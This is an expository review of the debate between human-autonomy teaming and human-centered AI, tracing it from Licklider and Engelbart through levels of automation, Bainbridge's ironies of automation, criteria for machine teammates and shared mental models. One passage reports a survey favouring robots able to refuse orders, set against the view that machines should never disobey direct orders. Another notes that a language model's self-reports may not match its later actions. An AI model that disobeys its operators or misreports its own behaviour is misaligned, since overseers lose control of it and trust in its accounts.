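# Tool or Teammate: The Debate Between Human-Autonomy Teaming and Human-Centered AI

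## Two ways of thinking about machines at work

Human-autonomy teaming is research and design that treats a machine with some freedom of action as a member of a team with people. Human-centered AI is a design approach that aims for both high automation and high human control, with people responsible for the results. Both deal with the same kinds of machine, including autopilots, drones, robots in factories and hospitals, and software that plans and carries out a job. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming want engineers to build these machines as teammates. Critics in human-centered AI reply that the word "teammate" misdescribes machines and misleads the people who work with them, and that engineers should build powerful tools that people control. The disagreement has roots in two American papers from the early 1960s.

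### A partner and a clerk

In 1960 most people who used a computer handed over a finished program and came back later for a printout. J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted a much closer partnership, modeled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, whose larva depends on the fig for food. He hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other in a similar way, and he compared the exchange to thinking with a colleague whose abilities complement one's own.

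He distinguished this from two other arrangements. In the first, which he called the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer, the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. In the second, engineers automate everything they can, and the people who remain do whatever proved too hard to automate.

Licklider admitted that he had little evidence that such a partnership would help. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and he was the only subject. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common definition, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He proposed that the computer do this clerical work, run simulations and test models against data. People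 would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events. In diagnosis and pattern matching, the computer would have a "clearly secondary status". Licklider thought this division of work might not last, since machines could in time outdo the brain at most things. He guessed that the partnership would be useful for about 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500.

Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) started with the person. Engelbart argued that people already think with the help of things outside their heads, and he sorted these aids into four classes: artifacts, language, methods and training. Anyone who can plan a memo on paper is already "augmented". He treated the computer as another artifact, though an unusually flexible one, and argued that improving it makes sense only as part of improving the whole system of a trained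 person with their equipment and methods. In his account, the greater intelligence belongs to that whole system.

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, illustrated this with an imaginary architect at a screen three feet across. The architect lays out a building on a hillside, moves it five feet, looks at it from the road above, and asks about glare. The computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

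*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a preprint review, traces today's dispute to these two papers, with Licklider at the head of the teammate line and Engelbart at the head of the tool line. This lineage is helpful but too simple. Tong calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal", a word that Licklider did not use and that fits poorly with the secondary status he gave the computer. Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk", which is a job title, and credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using a modern computer in this way. Licklider pictured two unlike partners and Engelbart pictured one better-equipped person, but they agreed that people should set the goals and judge the results.

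### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. They gave particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine while a computer handles the details of each movement. Brooks and Sheridan described a working example, a remote manipulator called SUPERMAN, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and supervised the machine as it did the well-defined subtasks. Brooks and Sheridan called the machine a "subordinate", a term also borrowed from human organisations, in this case from the chain of command.

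Supervisory control also changes the kind of instruction a person gives. Licklider had pointed out that people give computers steps to follow but give one another goals. The more a machine can work from a goal, the more steps it chooses itself, and the more it matters who approves them.

Sheridan and Verplank put this on a scale of ten levels of automation. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, adapted the scale for an advisory on autonomous vessels, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes its version. In short form:

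1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
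9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants.

Suppose a drone is searching a coast for a missing boat when a storm moves across its route. Its software works out a detour that avoids the storm but skips one inlet. At level 4, the detour appears on the operator's screen, and she must enter it herself or think of a better one. At level 5, the screen also has an approval button, and the drone turns when she presses it. At level 6, the drone turns after a countdown of perhaps thirty seconds unless she vetoes the change. At level 7, the drone turns at once, and a message then tells her that it will skip the inlet.

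The software computes the same detour each time, but the level determines what happens if the operator doesn't respond. If she is busy with a second drone, the first keeps flying toward the storm at level 5, while at level 6 it takes the detour and nobody searches the inlet. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The Bureau of Shipping also divided the levels at this point, naming levels 2 to 5 "smart" and levels 6 and 7 "semi-autonomy". At level 7 the operator can still send the drone back, but only after it has acted.

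However, a single number can't describe a system that automates some functions more than others. The drone might gather weather data with no human involvement but need approval for every turn. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Shipping standards use a similar division. In one of the grades that Bureau Veritas, a certification company, published for autonomous ships in 2019, the system gathers and analyses the information and starts the action, but a person has the authority to decide.

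Some specialists doubt that even the finer model describes real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agreed with another researcher that such models may not fit what operators do in complex systems, and that the mismatch between predictions and observations is frustrating. The ten levels still give the two camps a common vocabulary, but they also make it easy to assume that each step up the scale removes some of the person's work and leaves the rest unchanged.

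### The work that automation leaves behind

Parasuraman and colleagues rejected that assumption. In their view, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody has planned any support.

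Taking over in an emergency is one of those duties. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, as does the operator's sense of what the process is currently doing. That sense takes time to build up, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire it. Someone who must take over suddenly has not had that time, and must act when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on people who had learned to run the process by hand, and that their successors would not have that training.

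Monitoring, the other duty left to the operator, is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because a person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them.

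She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also argued that the plant should shut itself down where that is cheap and simple, and that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until operators can no longer recover. In one study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The most successful automated systems rarely need manual intervention, so they may need the most spending on operator training.

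Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and stories from plants, including one where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual. She did not measure how often automation fails in these ways, but the problems have lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited her list and used case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology to find where the ironies persist.

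Bainbridge concluded that it was no longer enough to divide work according to what people and machines each do best. Engineers also needed better ways for people and computers to collaborate, in which the computer might give advice, catch errors, improve the displays or take on some of the work at busy times. That description could fit a teammate or a good tool equally well.

### What a team is

Psychologists who study teams define a team more narrowly than most people do, as two or more people who work toward a shared goal, hold distinct roles, and depend on one another to reach the goal. This last condition, called interdependence, means that each member needs something from the others to do the work well. A surgeon and an anaesthetist meet all three conditions. Both want the patient to survive, neither can do the other's job, and what one does next depends on what the other has just done.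 Ten people who answer calls in the same call centre may share a manager and a target, but they are a group and hardly a team, because if one goes home, the other nine have a longer queue and otherwise work as before.

Interdependence makes teamwork laborious because team members have to keep one another informed, notice when someone is falling behind, and adjust their own plans accordingly.

A machine can easily have a distinct role, but the other parts of the definition are harder to meet. The search drone has an objective because somebody gave it one. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to sharing the operator's goal, and about what other conditions a machine must meet to count as a teammate.

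### The two camps

Support for teaming comes largely from researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, and in military and aviation laboratories. They work on jobs that move too fast, or involve too many vehicles, for one person to direct every action. Armed forces already use the term "manned-unmanned teaming", and several countries are developing "loyal wingman" drones to fly alongside a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot commands the drones, so members of a team in this sense can differ in rank. Supporters of teaming want designers to build machines that take part in coordination by making their intentions clear, choosing suitable moments to interrupt, accepting direction, and giving notice when they can no longer do their share.

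Many researchers in human-computer interaction and robot ethics are on the other side. According to *Automation*, a chapter of a textbook on human-computer interaction, the users of an automated system need to understand it, know how to delegate tasks to it, supervise its work and step in when necessary. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of the teammate idea, goes further. He wants designers to talk about powerful tools, or "supertools", instead of teammates, and he denies that more automation has to mean less human control. Robot ethicists also worry about responsibility. An employer can discipline a human colleague and a court can hold one liable, but neither can do much to a drone, and calling the drone a colleague may help its makers and operators avoid blame.

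In the coastal storm example, the two kinds of advice might lead to different screens, though an engineer could build both. A teaming designer would focus on how the drone communicates with the operator. The software would estimate whether she was busy, explain that the detour skips the inlet, and perhaps propose that the second drone cover it. A designer who followed Shneiderman would focus on the operator's instruments: a map that previews both routes, a setting she chooses in advance for how close to a storm the drone may fly, a switch that cancels the turn, and a record of who approved what.

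The debate is over whether designers should treat a machine that can choose and act with some freedom as something like a colleague or as an instrument that a person directs. One question is whether machines can do what team members do for one another. Another is whether people would trust a "teammate" more than a tool, check its work less, or blame it for someone else's mistake. For many systems, the two camps may approve the same design under different names, and much of the disagreement may be about those names.

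## What a machine must do to count as a teammate

Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to count as a teammate. Some look at how the machine behaves, others at how much freedom it has to act, and others at what the person working with it believes. A few think no machine can qualify. We can compare these tests using the search drone from the coastal storm, this time with its routing software at level 5 of the ten levels of automation.

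When the storm crosses the drone's path, this routing agent draws a new route on the operator's map, gives the storm as the reason, and lists the areas the drone would skip. The drone turns only if the operator presses the approval button. She can also reject the route, draw her own, or change the list of areas to search. If the agent loses its weather data, it sends her a fault message. Its only information about her is which buttons she presses, and it never prompts her to reconsider the search list.

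### Coordinating as people do

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) began with how people coordinate. In their account, participants must agree to work together, be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground.

The Basic Compact is a usually unspoken agreement to work together. Each party commits to the shared goals, sometimes at the expense of its own short-term ones, corrects misunderstandings when it notices them, and warns the others before dropping out. Drivers have a similar compact with strangers on the road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break it, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will move less predictably.

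The routing agent fulfills part of this compact. Its fault message warns that it can no longer do its share, which Klein and colleagues noted is a typical feature of models of teamwork among software agents. But they also wanted an agent to understand and accept the joint goals and its role in reaching them. The routing agent has a list of areas and a method for visiting them. It doesn't understand what the list is for, so it cannot set the list aside when the search changes.

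Mutual predictability holds in only one direction. The operator can see the whole route before the drone flies it. The agent cannot foresee that she will be busy with a second drone for the next two minutes, so it puts its proposal on the screen and the first drone continues toward the storm. A more adaptable agent might handle this better, but Klein and colleagues pointed out that the more an agent adapts to its operator, the harder it may be for her to predict, and the less willing she may be to adapt to it.

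Directability, the capacity to assess and change what another party is doing as priorities shift, is the requirement the routing agent meets most easily. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names it as one of two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. The other is observability, which means users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The routing agent has both properties, but so does much equipment that nobody calls a teammate.

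Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and it takes work to maintain. Klein and colleagues described an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. The routing agent and the operator have the same map, but the agent cannot detect whether she has looked at the new route, and it does not check with her.

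Most of the ten challenges in the paper's title develop these requirements. An agent should also read other people's signals, negotiate goals, help to manage attention, and limit the time and effort spent on coordination. Managing attention can be hard. When ice forms on one wing of an aircraft, the automation compensates for the uneven lift, and the crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observed that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. A person struggling with a task might judge that colleagues would want to know and tell them well before failing.

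They concluded in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with one another. At best, an agent might one day be a team member in the way a young child or a novice is, taking language literally and missing much of what matters. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) pointed to large advances in software that holds a dialogue, but they still listed choosing a good moment to interrupt a person among the open technical problems.

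### A threshold on the automation scale

Reviewers collecting experiments on human-autonomy teams need a simpler test that they can apply to a short description of a machine. *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, a slide presentation by Nathan McNeese of Clemson University, summarises the criteria that he and three colleagues used in such a review. Besides meeting the usual definition of a team, the group must include at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and "a significant degree of agency". Their search found 76 experiments that met these conditions, all of them simulations.

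The reviewers set level 5 as the threshold for significant autonomy because they thought people were unlikely to see a machine below that level as acting on its own. They called levels 5 and 6 partial autonomy, and level 7 and above high autonomy.

A machine at level 5 still needs a person's approval for every action, though. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which each participant monitored four simulated agents on a target-detection mission, shows how little this differs from level 4. In the "advice" condition, at level 4, an agent suggested what kind of target it had found and the participant decided. In the "consent" condition, at level 5, the agent marked the target itself and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. The search drone's operator likewise decides at both levels whether the drone turns.

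The routing agent therefore qualifies as a teammate, since it has its own role, it and the operator depend on each other, and it works at level 5, the lowest level that counts. The reviewers defended this threshold on the ground that an agent at level 5 makes proposals unprompted, so it seems to have some initiative. However, the ten levels do not depend on who starts the exchange. A car's navigation program that offers a faster road without being asked but leaves all the steering to the driver is at level 4. A dialog box that offers to install an update and waits for a click is at level 5, and few people would consider it a colleague.

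McNeese's own definition of human-AI teaming also fits poorly with the threshold, because it describes the technology as "independent of human control", and a drone that cannot turn without permission is not. A threshold at level 6 would fit the definition better, since a machine at that level goes ahead if the person does nothing.

Lyons and colleagues set a stricter standard, with five essentials for a human-autonomy team: a high level of agency in the machine, communication, an understanding of the machine's intent, shared mental models, and interdependence. By agency they meant both the capability and the authority to decide when and how to act. In their example, a fighter pilot trusts the autopilot completely and treats it much like the buttons in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a human wingman. The pilot's life depends on decisions made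 by both machines. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot does, but has to believe that the drone will help when it matters.

The routing agent fails on agency because it can fly a detour but lacks the authority to do so. It does better on the other four criteria. The planned route shows the operator what the drone intends to do. She and the agent need each other, since she could not plan every turn for two drones and it cannot act without her. Communication is adequate but narrow. The shared mental model covers the weather and the search area but not the operator, although such a model should include team members' understanding of one another.

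Autonomy alone would not settle whether a machine counts as a teammate either. Lyons and colleagues mentioned an automated warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people but has no apparent social relationship with them, and a robot seal that invites affection but has no autonomy. They also held that, because machines run on algorithms, the difference between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder".

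### What the operator believes

If the difference lies with the observer, one could ask whether people experience a machine as a teammate. *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) takes this approach. It defines teammate-likeness as the extent to which an operator perceives a machine as a teammate rather than "simply an instrumental tool", and divides that perception into six dimensions. The routing agent would probably fare as follows on each.

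- Agentic capability is the belief that the machine has some latitude to decide. Wynne and Lyons counted recommending a course of action as well as choosing one, so the agent probably passes.
- Benevolence is the belief that the machine means to help. A line on a map gives little reason for it. An agent could offer to take over a task because it had noticed that the operator was struggling, but this one has no means of noticing.
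- Task interdependence is the belief that each needs the other to do the job. An operator with two drones in the air would probably agree.
- Relationship-building concerns dealings beyond the task, such as taking an interest in the other person. The agent does none of this.
- Richness of communication covers the range of cues that pass between the two. A route, a reason and a list are clear, but they carry no emotional or social cues.
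- A synchronized mental model is the sense of being in step about the situation. The operator may have it while she and the agent are both dealing with the storm, and lose it when the agent proposes to skip the inlet where she thinks the boat is.

The agent therefore meets two of the six dimensions and perhaps a third, though another operator might judge it differently. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues described, about a third of workers said that a technology they used and regarded as intelligent was a teammate rather than a tool. Their reasons matched the six dimensions fairly well, but many also mentioned "humanness", and it was unclear whether this was a separate quality or just a general word for the rest. In a later experiment, people read descriptions of technology that scored high or low on the dimensions. Interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team each had a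 distinct link to greater commitment to the technology.

These results are based on what people say about machines they remember or read about. According to the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people who work with AI tend to see it as a subordinate and often find this work less meaningful than working with another person.

A perceptual test helps researchers predict behaviour, because people act on what they believe. Under this test, the same machine can be a teammate to the day-shift operator and a tool to the night-shift operator. A designer could also raise the routing agent's score by making its messages warmer, without improving its routes.

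### Whether any machine could qualify

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines do not meet the requirements for a successful teammate. They held that people would look for human qualities in a machine partner, including a humanlike mental model and a sense of self, and would reject it when they did not find them. They saw trust as a particular obstacle because it requires each party to understand that both will suffer if trust is lost, which they believed a machine cannot understand. In their view, machines and animals could assist a human team but could not be members of it. They recommended groups in which people and robots make up for one another's weaknesses, without putting a robot in a human's place.

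Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) took up these objections in *There is No "AI" in Teams*, a report from a University of Maryland laboratory. Despite the title, they argued that machines can be teammates. They called Groom and Nass's position circular, since anyone who defines teammates as human has already excluded machines. That criticism is fair to the claim that teaming is inherently human, but it does not apply to the prediction that people will reject machine partners, which experiments can test. The workers who called their technology a teammate are some evidence against that prediction, although nobody had asked them to rely on the technology in danger.

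Carter-Browne and colleagues distinguished emotional trust, which grows out of concern and personal ties, from cognitive trust, which is an expectation that someone is competent and reliable. They accepted that machines cannot currently have emotional trust, but argued that a machine could track how well each teammate performs and estimate whether that person will finish the next task. They also argued that a machine can be vulnerable, because it may need someone else's input to reach its objective. A footnote gives the example of the drunken sailor from the old song, whose mistakes may damage the output of an AI teammate that is not watching him all the time.

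The machine that Carter-Browne and colleagues describe is vulnerable only in the thin sense that it can fail to finish a task. A spreadsheet formula also fails when somebody types the wrong number into the cell it needs, and we would not say that it had taken a risk. Carter-Browne and colleagues could answer that their machine, unlike the formula, would estimate the risk before depending on the sailor. But if the search fails, the missing crew and the operator suffer, while the routing agent loses nothing that it could care about. Groom and Nass were asking for a partner with something to lose, so the routing agent does not meet their standard.

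Carter-Browne and colleagues still set conditions that the routing agent does not meet. They required a team to have at least two people, because group interactions change when a third member joins, and they required the AI to communicate with more than one of them. A machine that deals with a single operator is part of a pair, or a personal assistant. The routing agent would meet these conditions if it also sent its routes to a rescue boat's crew and answered their questions.

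The routing agent would still lack what they called an independent and shareable view of the team's goals. It can report that a detour skips the inlet, but it could not argue that the inlet should come first. In their example of a disaster-relief team, an AI in a ground vehicle receives an order to search one location, senses that people are more likely to be at another, and tells its human teammates. They thought such a machine should report conflicts between an order and the team's goals, but that designers should ensure it never disobeys a direct order. Lyons and colleagues, however, cited a survey on autonomous weapons in which most respondents wanted robots to be able to refuse orders that broke the rules of engagement.

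Carter-Browne and colleagues also required a team to have a boundary, so that people know who is on it. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, observed that AI built into everyday software blurs the line between team members and the infrastructure they use. The routing agent stays distinct because it has its own messages and button. If the same calculations ran silently inside the map program, the operator might never think of them as anyone's contribution.

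Working dogs offer another reply to the sceptics. A search dog and its handler have different jobs, and neither could do the other's. The handler reads the dog's posture, and the dog responds to the handler's signals. The dog does not know that somebody has reported a person missing, and searches because training has made searching rewarding. Yet handlers commonly call the pair a team. If they are right, a team member does not need a human understanding of the mission, and lacking one does not rule machines out. Groom and Nass could still maintain that animals only assist, but they would then be using "team" more narrowly than handlers do.

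The comparison with a dog is weaker support for calling the routing agent a teammate than it seems. A dog has a stake in the partnership that the agent lacks, because it gets tired and frightened, can come to harm, and has a bond with its handler that matters to it. It also notices when its handler is distracted. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) leaves open how far the analogy goes, and calls for research on mechanisms of human-AI teaming that may or may not resemble those between people or between people and animals. The committee also found that AI developers unfamiliar with research on teams too often assume they know what makes an AI a good teammate.

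Applied to the routing agent, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Proposed by | Does the agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Klein and colleagues | In part | It warns of faults but cannot understand or accept the goals |
| Mutual predictability | Klein and colleagues | In part | The operator can predict it, and it cannot predict her |
| Directability | Klein and colleagues | Yes | She can reject or change any route |
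| Common ground | Klein and colleagues | In part | They share a map, but it cannot tell what she has seen |
| Interdependence, a unique role and significant agency | McNeese | Yes | Level 5 is the lowest level the reviewers accepted |
| High level of agency | Lyons and colleagues | No | It has no authority to act without approval |
| Clear intent and interdependence | Lyons and colleagues | Yes | It shows its plan, and each needs the other |
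| Communication and shared mental models | Lyons and colleagues | In part | Both leave out the operator's own state |
| Perceived teammate-likeness | Wynne and Lyons | Depends on the operator | It probably meets two or three of six dimensions |
| At least two people, and a machine with its own view of the goals | Carter-Browne and colleagues | No | It serves one person and takes the goals as given |
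| Humanlike mental models, and an understanding of what lost trust costs | Groom and Nass | No | It has no sense of self and nothing to lose |

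## Shared mental models between people and machines

A mental model is a person's working picture of some part of the world, which they use to explain and predict how it behaves. A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar or compatible models of their work and of one another. Lyons and colleagues made this one of their five essentials for a human-autonomy team. Researchers have ways to measure it, unlike most criteria for a teammate.

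Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out the idea in 1993 as a way to study how teams should train. They proposed that each member has as many as four models:

- The task model covers what the team has to do, what might happen along the way, and how to deal with it.
- The equipment model covers the technical systems that the team uses and how they work.
- The team model covers what the other members are like, including their habits and beliefs.
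- The team interaction model covers who does what, and who talks to whom, how, and how often.

Suppose the search for the missing boat also involves a lifeboat, and the drone's camera finds a capsized hull. The lifeboat's captain turns toward it at once. The drone's operator doesn't call him, because she knows that he has the drone's pictures on his own screen and dislikes radio chatter while steering. He knows her job is to keep the camera on the hull. Both know that people in the water drift with the tide, so he steers a little down-tide and she sends the second drone the same way. Each has predicted what the other will do and need, so neither has to ask. The silence would be dangerous if either person's mental model were wrong, for example if his screen had failed and she didn't know it could.

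Later researchers often reduce the four models to two, one of the task and one of the team. They also distinguish a mental model from situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is happening at the moment. Mica Endsley, who developed that concept, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The captain uses his knowledge of tides in every search, but his awareness that a particular hull is drifting toward rocks lasts only as long as that situation does.

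### Scoring how much a team shares

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask team members questions and compare the answers. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the methods. With a questionnaire, similarity is the share of questions that two teammates answer the same way. With a concept map, each person links the ideas they think belong together, and the researcher looks for links that appear in both maps.

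One simple score is the number of links both people drew divided by the number of distinct links either drew. Suppose the operator and the captain draw six links each. Both link tide to drift, drift to search area, storm to route, and fuel to range. The operator adds two links about the drone's camera, and the captain adds two about the lifeboat's engine. They share four links out of eight, so their score is 4/8, or 0.5.

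A score of 0.5 may be good enough here, since the links that differ concern each person's own equipment. A perfect score can also mislead. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who developed many of these measures, pointed out that teammates can agree and all be wrong. For example, the operator and the captain might both believe, incorrectly, that the drone can fly in heavy rain. Researchers therefore also score accuracy by comparing each person's answers with a correct set or an expert's. They can test people on their own role or on their teammates' roles. Cooke found that teams often learn more about one another's roles over time, and that this is associated with better performance.

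In a field study of 71 military combat teams, teams whose members had more similar mental models of the task and of teamwork performed better. Other researchers found similar links in simulated air combat and in business games, though some studies of the models' accuracy found only a marginal effect. These are correlations, and practice may make teams both agree more and perform better. The measurements are also imperfect, because researchers learn only about what they think to ask, and asking can change a person's model. For example, an operator asked how trustworthy an AI is may become more suspicious of it.

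### When one party is software

For Andrews and colleagues, anything that leads a system to expect something of its task or its teammates, and so to act usefully in advance, can count as a mental model. By this definition, the routing agent's weather data and its method for drawing routes amount to a task model. The agent has no team model, and neither do most single-purpose systems, because they make no inferences about the people who use them. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper on long projects that involve software agents, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) similarly use "understands" to refer only to the records an agent keeps and the actions it produces.

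In 2010 Jonker and colleagues proposed that two parties share a mental model to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions. To test this, a researcher could ask a human operator and a drone's routing agent which area the drone will search next, and whether it can get there before its fuel runs low. The agent's answer might come straight from a stored value. Deep-learning systems are harder to question because it is hard to tell what their predictions depend on. In 2022 Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI cannot easily be interviewed or fill in a rating scale. A modern language model can do both, but its answers may not match what it later does.

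Similarity is also the wrong measure for much of what the operator needs to know. The routing agent never turns the drone without approval, and it will not adapt if she believes otherwise, so her belief should be judged by whether it is correct.

Researchers have little direct evidence about shared mental models between people and machines. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and listed shared mental models among the topics that researchers concentrate on. But Andrews and colleagues (2022) found no study that had measured the models of both the human and the AI members of a team, and no version of the concept that had been quantitatively linked to better performance by such a team. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) still reported few attempts at such research,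 and attributed this to the difficulty of defining the AI's model and measuring the shared one.

The most relevant studies each leave something out. In *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams*, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017) described how a robot could track goals, roles and the state of its teammates, but they did not build the system. Gervits and colleagues (2020) built one and reported benefits in a virtual task that people and robots did together. However, the robots shared their models with one another, and the study did not measure the person's model. Hanna and Richards relied on people's own ratings of how well they and a virtual character understood each other, and found that higher ratings were associated with more trust.

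Such ratings measure how much people think they share a mental model, which can differ from how much they actually do. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, believing that a teammate was artificial changed participants' ratings of how well the team thought together but had no significant effect on how similar their mental models were.

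### What the person expects of the machine

Researchers can study a person's model of a machine by watching when she accepts its advice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) treated this model as the person's division of cases into those where she trusts the machine and those where she doesn't. They studied what happens when the developer replaces the machine with a more accurate one. In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes its errors on elderly patients.

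Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues adapted the idea into a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old routing agent proposes a good route in 80 of 100 test storms, and the new one does so in 85. The new agent succeeds in 68 of the 80 storms that the old one handled well, so its compatibility is 68/80, or 0.85. In the other 12, the operator has learned to expect a good route and gets a bad one. The new agent's total is still higher because it also handles 17 of the 20 storms where the old one failed, so comparing only the totals would miss the 12 storms where the new agent fails and the old one didn't. We would expect a compatibility of 0.85 if the new agent's mistakes were unrelated to the old agent's.

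The harm from an update depends on which cases the operator trusts the machine to handle. If she checks every route in a narrow channel, a new error there may do little harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore called an update "locally compatible" with a particular user if it keeps every correct answer in the cases where that user trusts the machine.

To test the effect on people, they built an online game in which players sorted objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents when it was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. Players could also get the correct answer without Marvin, but that earned nothing. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

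Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, it still failed on the same kind of object, but less often. For others, it failed only on a smaller set of those objects, such as small blue squares. For a third group, it began failing on objects it had previously got right, and these players did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate version. The update that introduced no new errors improved results. Players could not become experts at the task itself, which isolated the effect of their expectations, but an experienced doctor might notice a bad recommendation even in a case where she normally trusts the system.

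Bansal and colleagues also trained ordinary prediction models on data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new versions were better overall, but their compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version failed on 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right. Developers can reduce these new errors by adding an adjustable penalty for them during training. Up to a point, the penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

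Another way to improve the operator's model is to show her more of what the machine is doing, which researchers call agent transparency. Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues based their approach on Endsley's three levels, so a display can show what the agent proposes, why, and what it expects to happen. Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested such displays in 2016, in a simulation where each participant directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not considered outside information such as the commander's intentions.

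Participants made better decisions when the display added the agent's reasons, and better still when it added expected outcomes. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase, although they had in earlier studies. The agent's advice was equally good in every condition, so participants gained by judging better when to follow it. The design favoured the participants, however, because they had information that the agent lacked. An operator without such information would probably gain less from seeing the agent's reasons.

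### What the machine expects of the person

The routing agent would be helped by a model of its operator when choosing when to interrupt. Engineers have tried to tell how busy a person is by measuring heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, but these also respond to other things. Another method gives the person a trivial extra job, such as pressing a button occasionally, and treats lapses as a sign that the main job is taking all of their attention. Some programs infer what people are trying to achieve from their choices, and others infer what people know from what they can see. The older rule-based versions worked in small tests but failed easily in larger settings.

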